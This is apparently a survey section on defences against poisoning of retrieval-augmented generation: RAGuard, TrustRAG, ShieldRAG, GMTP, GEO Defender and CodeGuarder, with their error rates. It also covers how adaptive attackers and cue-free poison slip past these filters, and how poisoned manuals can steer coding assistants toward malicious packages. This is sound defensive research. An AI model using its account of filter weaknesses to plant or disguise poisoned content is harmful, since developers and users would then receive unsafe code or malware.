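A classic spam classifier scores a page once, before anyone searches. Most poisoning filters run after the retriever has picked texts for a question, and they remove suspicious ones before the model reads them. They can therefore compare each text with the question and with the other results. They check for four main signs, three of which resemble features of web spam.

| Warning sign | Closest spam feature | Why honest documentation may show it |
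|---|---|---|
| Unnatural wording, measured by perplexity | Improbable word sequences | A page that mixes prose, code and error messages reads unevenly |
| Unusually close match to the question | Keyword stuffing | A good answer repeats the question's terms |
| Several near-identical texts | Copied pages | Versions and mirrors of a manual share most of their text |
| Contradiction with other results | No close equivalent | Instructions change between versions |

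### RAGuard step by step

RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe, combines the first two signs. It works as follows:

1. It draws 1,000 random texts from the collection and measures them to learn what is normal.
2. It retrieves 15 texts for a question instead of the usual five, so that clean texts make up more of the results.
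3. It splits each text in two and measures the perplexity of each half.
4. It flags a text if the difference between the halves falls in the most extreme 2.5% at either end, if the higher of the two perplexities is in the top 2.5%, or if the text's similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%.
5. It removes every flagged text and gives the model the best five that remain.

The perplexity score is an average over words, like the one Ntoulas and colleagues used on web spam, but GPT-2, a small language model, estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. In an invented example, the first half of a text scores 3.0 and the second half 5.5. If 95% of the sampled texts have a difference between −1.8 and 1.7, the filter flags this text for its difference of −2.5, even though its average, about 4.25, might look ordinary.

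Splitting the texts before scoring them made filtering much more accurate in the tests. On Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million texts, a filter that scored whole texts missed 40.7% of the poisoned texts from the PoisonedRAG attack and wrongly flagged 69.7% of the clean ones. RAGuard missed 3.8% and wrongly flagged 2.8%. Across five collections and four attacks, RAGuard missed between 0.1% and 8.5%. No single check did as well. Without the perplexity checks, the similarity check missed between 30.5% and 79.8% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

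RAGuard's similarity check, as printed, can't be what the researchers ran. It takes its cut-off from random texts, most of them unrelated to the question. In a collection of 2.7 million, about 67,000 texts would exceed that cut-off for any question, and the 15 the retriever picked would almost certainly be among them, so RAGuard would delete every result. Kumar and Sahaym, who rebuilt RAGuard for their own experiments, took the cut-offs from clean texts the retriever had returned for other questions.

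The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee, which is weak for two reasons. It multiplies the miss rates of the three checks, so if each check missed half the poison, together they would miss only an eighth. This assumes the checks fail independently, but someone who writes a page to pass all three can make them fail together. The printed formula also never guarantees more than about 3% correct answers when the model reads five texts, while the experiments measured 97% or more.

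Cheng and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to evade RAGuard. It missed between 0.8% and 7.7% of the attack texts, which they treat as evidence of robustness. But on all three main collections, RAGuard caught the second attack more often than the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack. An attack designed to evade a filter should be harder to catch than one that ignores it, so the second attack was a weak test.

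The perplexity checks would be especially hard to apply to software manuals. Many pages start with prose and end with code, so the two halves may differ widely in perplexity even when the page is honest. If RAGuard learned its normal range from such pages, it would accept larger differences and catch less poison. If it learned the range from ordinary prose, it would flag many honest manuals.

### Clusters, hidden words and second searches

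TrustRAG looks for near-identical texts by grouping the retrieved texts according to their vectors and treating a tight group as suspicious. It then checks how much wording the members share, so that it doesn't discard a clean text along with the poisoned ones. Finally, it has the model compare the remaining texts with the model's own knowledge. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *BiRD* that poisoned texts cluster because the attacker has moved all of them towards the same question. Their filter uses each retrieved text as a new query. If the new search returns much the same texts in the same order as the original question did, the text is probably poisoned. The filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate by up to 54% and added less than a second per question on average.

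Tests of TrustRAG differ on how many clean texts it removes. Cheng and colleagues found that it missed at most 7.9% of PoisonedRAG texts but removed between 55% and 69% of the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym ran the code released by TrustRAG's developers on lists of ten texts, and it removed 99.6% of the poisoned texts and 12.2% of the clean ones.

They then gave TrustRAG only the five texts that the retriever ranked highest, as TrustRAG's own code does. All five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model nothing to read for 84 questions. This result is near-perfect if measured by the poison removed, although the filter had not separated good texts from bad ones.

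These tests all used five poisoned texts per question. Gadey and colleagues planted only one code sample per task, so a cluster filter would have no group to find. The official manual and its mirrors, however, may form the kind of group that TrustRAG flags as suspicious.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that looks for individual words that don't belong. It finds up to ten words that contribute most to a text's match with the question, hides each one in turn, and uses BERT, a small language model, to estimate how likely the original word is in that position. The filter removes the text if the average probability of the five least likely words is below a tenth of the average for 1,000 sets of clean texts.

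GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poison from three attacks on three collections. A perplexity filter did as well on two of the attacks but removed only 21% to 62% of the poison from the third, which produced more natural text. GMTP made searches on clean collections somewhat worse. On one, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132. GMTP also relies on the attacker having tuned words to suit the retriever. Gadey and colleagues' attacker had no access to the retriever, so the samples in that study might contain no such words.

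Checking for contradictions has worked poorly by itself. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of retrieved texts that don't contradict one another. Kumar and Sahaym's version of this filter missed 79% to 100% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 19% to 53% of the clean ones. A likely reason is that five planted texts agree with one another, so the largest consistent set may be the poisoned one.

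*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks for contradictions at the end of a longer process. It first removes texts that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question. The model then writes a separate answer from each remaining text, and ShieldRAG searches for new evidence about each answer, excluding the texts already used. Finally, the model discards conflicting and unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines the rest with information from its training.

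Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B against a mix of three attacks, with five poisoned texts per question. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer to between 64% and 88% of the questions. With TrustRAG it did so for 13% to 21%, and with ShieldRAG for 5% to 14%.

They also tested an attacker who knew the retriever and the filter's cut-offs and could revise the texts up to ten times per question. The average number of poisoned texts that got past the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five, but the attacker's success rate rose only from 20% to 27% because the later steps still worked. Among these filters, this is the most reassuring result against an informed attacker, though the attacker adapted only to the first filter.

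The later steps benefit here from the model's prior knowledge, which may help less with code. Without any retrieved text, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56% to 82% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 82% to 94%, so the models could often recognise a false answer. A model would know less about a library newer than its training data, and there may be no second manual for ShieldRAG to find.

### What the test poison gave away

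Three groups tested perplexity filters against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and got very different results. Kim and colleagues' filter removed 99.6% of the poisoned texts, Cheng and colleagues' missed 40.7%, and Kumar and Sahaym's missed all of them. Their setups differed in several ways, most notably in what the attacker knew about the retriever. Kim and colleagues' attacker knew how it worked and tuned the text to it, which tends to leave odd wording. Kumar and Sahaym's attacker didn't, and the text read normally. Texts from the same named attack can therefore differ in how hard they are to detect.

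Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences to see what the filters could have been detecting. Eight certainly used test poison with the same surface cue, which comes from how the original attack's program assembles its texts and is unrelated to the false claim in them. Five others used poison with a different surface cue, and two used poison made in other ways. For the remaining six, the published material didn't show which kind of poison was used.

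RAGForensics, which traces a wrong answer to the texts that caused it, was tested on poison of the first kind, so its high detection rates may depend partly on the cue. It may rely on the cue less than a filter does, because it uses a model to judge what each text supports.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at the setting intended for deployment. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a filter recognises poisoned pages or deletes most of the pages it checks. Three evaluations removed the cue, but none reported the effect on false positives.

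Kumar and Sahaym then removed the cues, kept the false claims the same, and gave every defence the same texts to judge. They used four collections of between 21,000 and 34,000 texts, covering general, medical, financial and legal questions. The retriever still found 93% of the altered texts in the general collection and 96% in the medical one.

| Filter and questions | Miss rate with the cue | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate without it | AUROC without it |
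|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, general | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% | 0.758 |
| TrustRAG, medical | 0% | 82.7% | 1.3% | None, because it gives no score |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier, medical | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 0.953 |

The general and medical tests removed different cues because the poison stood out in a different way in each collection. The RAGuard result is the most direct evidence, since the texts came from PoisonedRAG's developers and only the cue changed. Even with the cue, RAGuard missed a larger share here than the 3.8% in its developers' test, probably because this test used a rebuilt version with a different retriever and a much smaller collection.

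On the medical questions, a detector that measured one surface feature and ignored what the text said caught all the poison with no false alarms. Four of the eight scoring methods that Kumar and Sahaym compared also caught all of it. Their scores therefore can't show that the methods had learned anything about poisoning.

Not every filter depended on the cue. TrustRAG's released code, given ten texts per question, removed 99.6% of the general-knowledge poison with the cue and 98.0% without it. It relied on how similar the five planted texts were to each other, which stayed the same without the cue.

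In 15 of the paper's 16 combinations of collection and attack, the researchers generated the poison themselves from published templates. Each result rests on 40 test questions, most of the filters are the researchers' own versions, and the collections contained no software documentation. The researchers propose two measures of how strongly a set of test poison stands out, which anyone can calculate without running a filter. These correctly indicated which collections would make filters look perfect, but gave the wrong direction for 40 of the 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

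### How AUROC can stay high when the decision fails

RAGuard's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks poisoned texts above clean ones, fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Without the cue, Kumar and Sahaym's classifier let through nearly all the poisoned texts, even though its AUROC was still 0.953 (by coincidence, RAGuard's original figure).

This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a filter compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a filter flags every text that scores at least 0.5. In testing, poisoned texts score about 0.98 and clean ones under 0.3. Then someone plants four poisoned texts without the cue, and each scores 0.20. Of 20 clean texts, 19 score under 0.10 and one scores 0.30. Each poisoned text scores higher than 19 of the 20 clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But none reaches 0.5, so the filter misses all four.

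An operator who moved the threshold to 0.15 would catch all four and wrongly flag one clean text in 20. Kumar and Sahaym found that changing the threshold also partly restored their classifier. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean texts, it missed 32.1% of the poison instead of 98.6%. But an operator would have difficulty knowing that the threshold needs to move, because they have no examples of the new poison and the clean texts' scores have not changed.

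The classifier had learned to rely on the cue. When the researchers removed the one input that tracked it, the miss rate in a follow-up run fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. A different type of classifier, given all the same inputs, missed nothing. Neither fix helped once both cues were gone. The original classifier's AUROC then fell to 0.503, no better than guessing, so changing its threshold would not help.

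Strong cues also keep developers from telling a good threshold from a bad one during testing. They push nearly every score close to 0 or 1, so any threshold in between gives the same decisions. In 12 of 26 tests, three rules for setting the threshold produced identical decisions.

Kumar and Sahaym recommend that researchers report the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold they would deploy, and compare filters at the same false-positive rate. They do not consider a filter a detector if it misses nothing but flags more than half of the clean texts. They also recommend running at least two controls, each removing a different cue, and confirming that the retriever still finds the altered texts and that these texts still contain the attacker's claim.

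In their last test, an attacker who knew about the classifier could try up to 500 versions of each text and learn each time whether it got through. The classifier passed 97.7% of the resulting texts. The 2004 model of spam filtering as a game describes this situation, in which each attempt takes the attacker almost no effort.

### When poison is rare

In these experiments, between 9% and 75% of the texts that Kumar and Sahaym's classifier classified were poisoned. An index of documentation is likely to contain a far smaller share.

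Suppose an index holds 100,000 pages, ten of them poisoned, and its operator scans them all with a filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of clean pages. The filter flags about 5,000 clean pages along with the nine poisoned ones, so fewer than one flag in 500 is correct. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

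For half its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only nine of the 99,990 clean pages, or about one in 11,000. None of the filters above comes near that rate across its tests. RAGuard sets its cut-offs from 1,000 sampled texts, and Kumar and Sahaym set most of theirs from 200 or fewer, samples too small to measure an error rate of one in 11,000.

Most of these filters avoid the human workload by deleting texts automatically when someone asks a question. With 15 texts per question and a 5% false-positive rate, such a filter removes an average of 0.75 clean texts each time. If a library has only one manual, the filter would remove it for about one question in 20, and the developer would see no sign of the deletion. When RAGuard has removed every text, it retrieves twice as many, but here the additional texts would be about other libraries.

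The page's owner would not know either, and so could not appeal, unless the operator recorded and reported each deletion.

### Demoting over-optimised pages

A milder response is to rank a suspicious page lower, as Cormack and colleagues did with web spam. Li and colleagues do this in GEO Defender, a defence against pages rewritten to win more citations from AI search engines. Such pages are accurate and read well, so the warning signs above do little to identify them.

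The first of GEO Defender's two parts is a reranker. Li and colleagues start with an existing reranking model, leave its parameters unchanged, and train a small add-on to correct its scores. The training examples teach the add-on to rank a rewritten page below both its original and another relevant, honest page. Another training goal keeps it from changing the order of the honest pages.

The correction for a document d and question q is

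r(q, d) = log(π_new(d)/π_old(d)),

where π_old and π_new are the shares of the ranking that d receives before and after the add-on. If a rewritten page's share falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the correction is log(0.05/0.30), or about −1.8. A positive value would mean a promotion.

The second part is a set of lessons on how to use sources, written into the model's prompt. A separate model builds the lessons by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed. Failures include ignoring good pages as well as citing manipulated ones, so the lessons also describe signs that a page is honest.

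Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples and tested it on 616, using five models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. The defence cut the average success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, while a fixed warning in the prompt about manipulated sources cut it only to 46.98%. The 36 examples came from three of the seven rewriting methods tested, but the defence also worked against the other four.

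Both parts contributed. On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut the attack's success rate from 45.45% to 10.06%, the lessons alone cut it to 10.39%, and the combination cut it to 5.03%. However, adding the lessons to the reranker reduced the use of honest evidence. With the reranker alone, answers used 98.79% as much honest evidence as they did when no page had been rewritten. With both parts, they used 86.68% as much, slightly below the 89.66% for the undefended system under attack. An operator who cares most about keeping good pages in use might choose the reranker alone.

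These results may not carry over to poisoned documentation. The main tests used web pages that stayed faithful to the original facts, so they didn't include a manual with an unsafe instruction. They also didn't include code documentation or an attacker who knew about the defence. Each question had one rewritten page among ten candidates, and the other nine could supply the answer. Honest projects also have reason to edit their manuals to make them easier for AI tools to use. A reranker that learned to prefer unedited pages might demote those manuals and miss an attacker who wrote plainly.

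### Checking the generated code

A defence can also act on what the model writes. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to the model's prompt to counteract flawed examples that the retriever may have found. It doesn't remove any pages.

The advice comes from a database of past vulnerabilities. For each one, a language model records what the code was for, why it was unsafe and how its developers fixed it. When a developer makes a request, CodeGuarder splits it into smaller tasks and looks up advice for each. It keeps the five riskiest tasks, judging risk by how often models make the related mistakes. For a task that involves copying a string in C, for example, the advice may be to use a function that limits the length.

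Without poisoning, CodeGuarder raised the average share of secure code from 60.8% to 73.1%. The paper reports this as a 20.12% improvement because it divides the 12-point gain by the original share. It gives improvements of 31.53% and 21.91%, apparently calculated the same way, for two kinds of poisoning attack in which the attacker added existing vulnerable code.

Gadey and colleagues tested their own attack against CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to the prompt. The defence lowered the attack's success rate from 80–93% to 40–71%, depending on the model. In the worst case, about 60 of the 85 attempts still succeeded.

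One possible reason is how CodeGuarder ranks risks. Null-pointer flaws get a weight of 0.40 because they make up 40% of models' accidental mistakes. Path traversal, the flaw that Gadey and colleagues use as an example, gets 0.01 because it isn't on the list. If a request has more than five tasks, advice on path traversal may be the first that CodeGuarder drops. An attacker chooses flaws on purpose, so the frequency of accidental ones is a poor guide to what the poisoned page contains.

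Two other checks examine the payload, the part of the output that would do the harm. For a malicious package, the assistant can look up every package name in the code before installing anything, and should stop if a name isn't registered. This would have caught the unclaimed names in companies' llms.txt files until someone registered them. If the package exists, the assistant can check its age, its publisher and public lists of malware. A week-old package called "matplotlib_safe" from an unknown publisher would stand out even if the page recommending it were perfectly written.

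A legitimate new package would also be young and unfamiliar, so a lookup should usually prompt a question to the developer, not block the package. None of the filter studies above tested such a lookup, and its error rates are unknown. An attacker can change almost every sentence on a page but still has to get the model to name the package. Waiting for that package to age or taking over an established one takes more effort than rewording the page.

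For a security flaw, the equivalent check is static analysis, which scans code for dangerous patterns without running it. The CodeGuarder study by Lin and colleagues used a scanner that covers seven programming languages and more than 50 types of flaw, with a precision of 96%. Precision doesn't show how many flaws the scanner misses, and a flaw that depends on how several files work together may not match any pattern. Lin and colleagues also note that a separate scan adds a delay, which matters to a developer waiting for a suggestion.

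Scanning the code has one large advantage over scanning pages because bad code is common. Without CodeGuarder, about 39% of the code in Lin and colleagues' unpoisoned test was insecure. If a scanner caught 90% of insecure code and wrongly flagged 5% of secure code, then in 100 such programs it would catch about 35 of the 39 insecure ones and wrongly flag about three others, so 92% of its warnings would be right. The benchmark's tasks were chosen to test security, so everyday code is probably safer. But even if only 5% of programs were insecure, about half the warnings would be right, compared with fewer than one in 500 for the page filter with the same error rates.

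A scanner can flag a flaw whether it came from a poisoned page or from the model itself, and the developer can fix it either way. A warning therefore doesn't prove that a page is poisoned, but it can start the search for one, in place of the user complaint that RAGForensics relies on. An assistant that reported failed scans and suspicious package names, along with the pages it had read, would give the index operator a short list to check.
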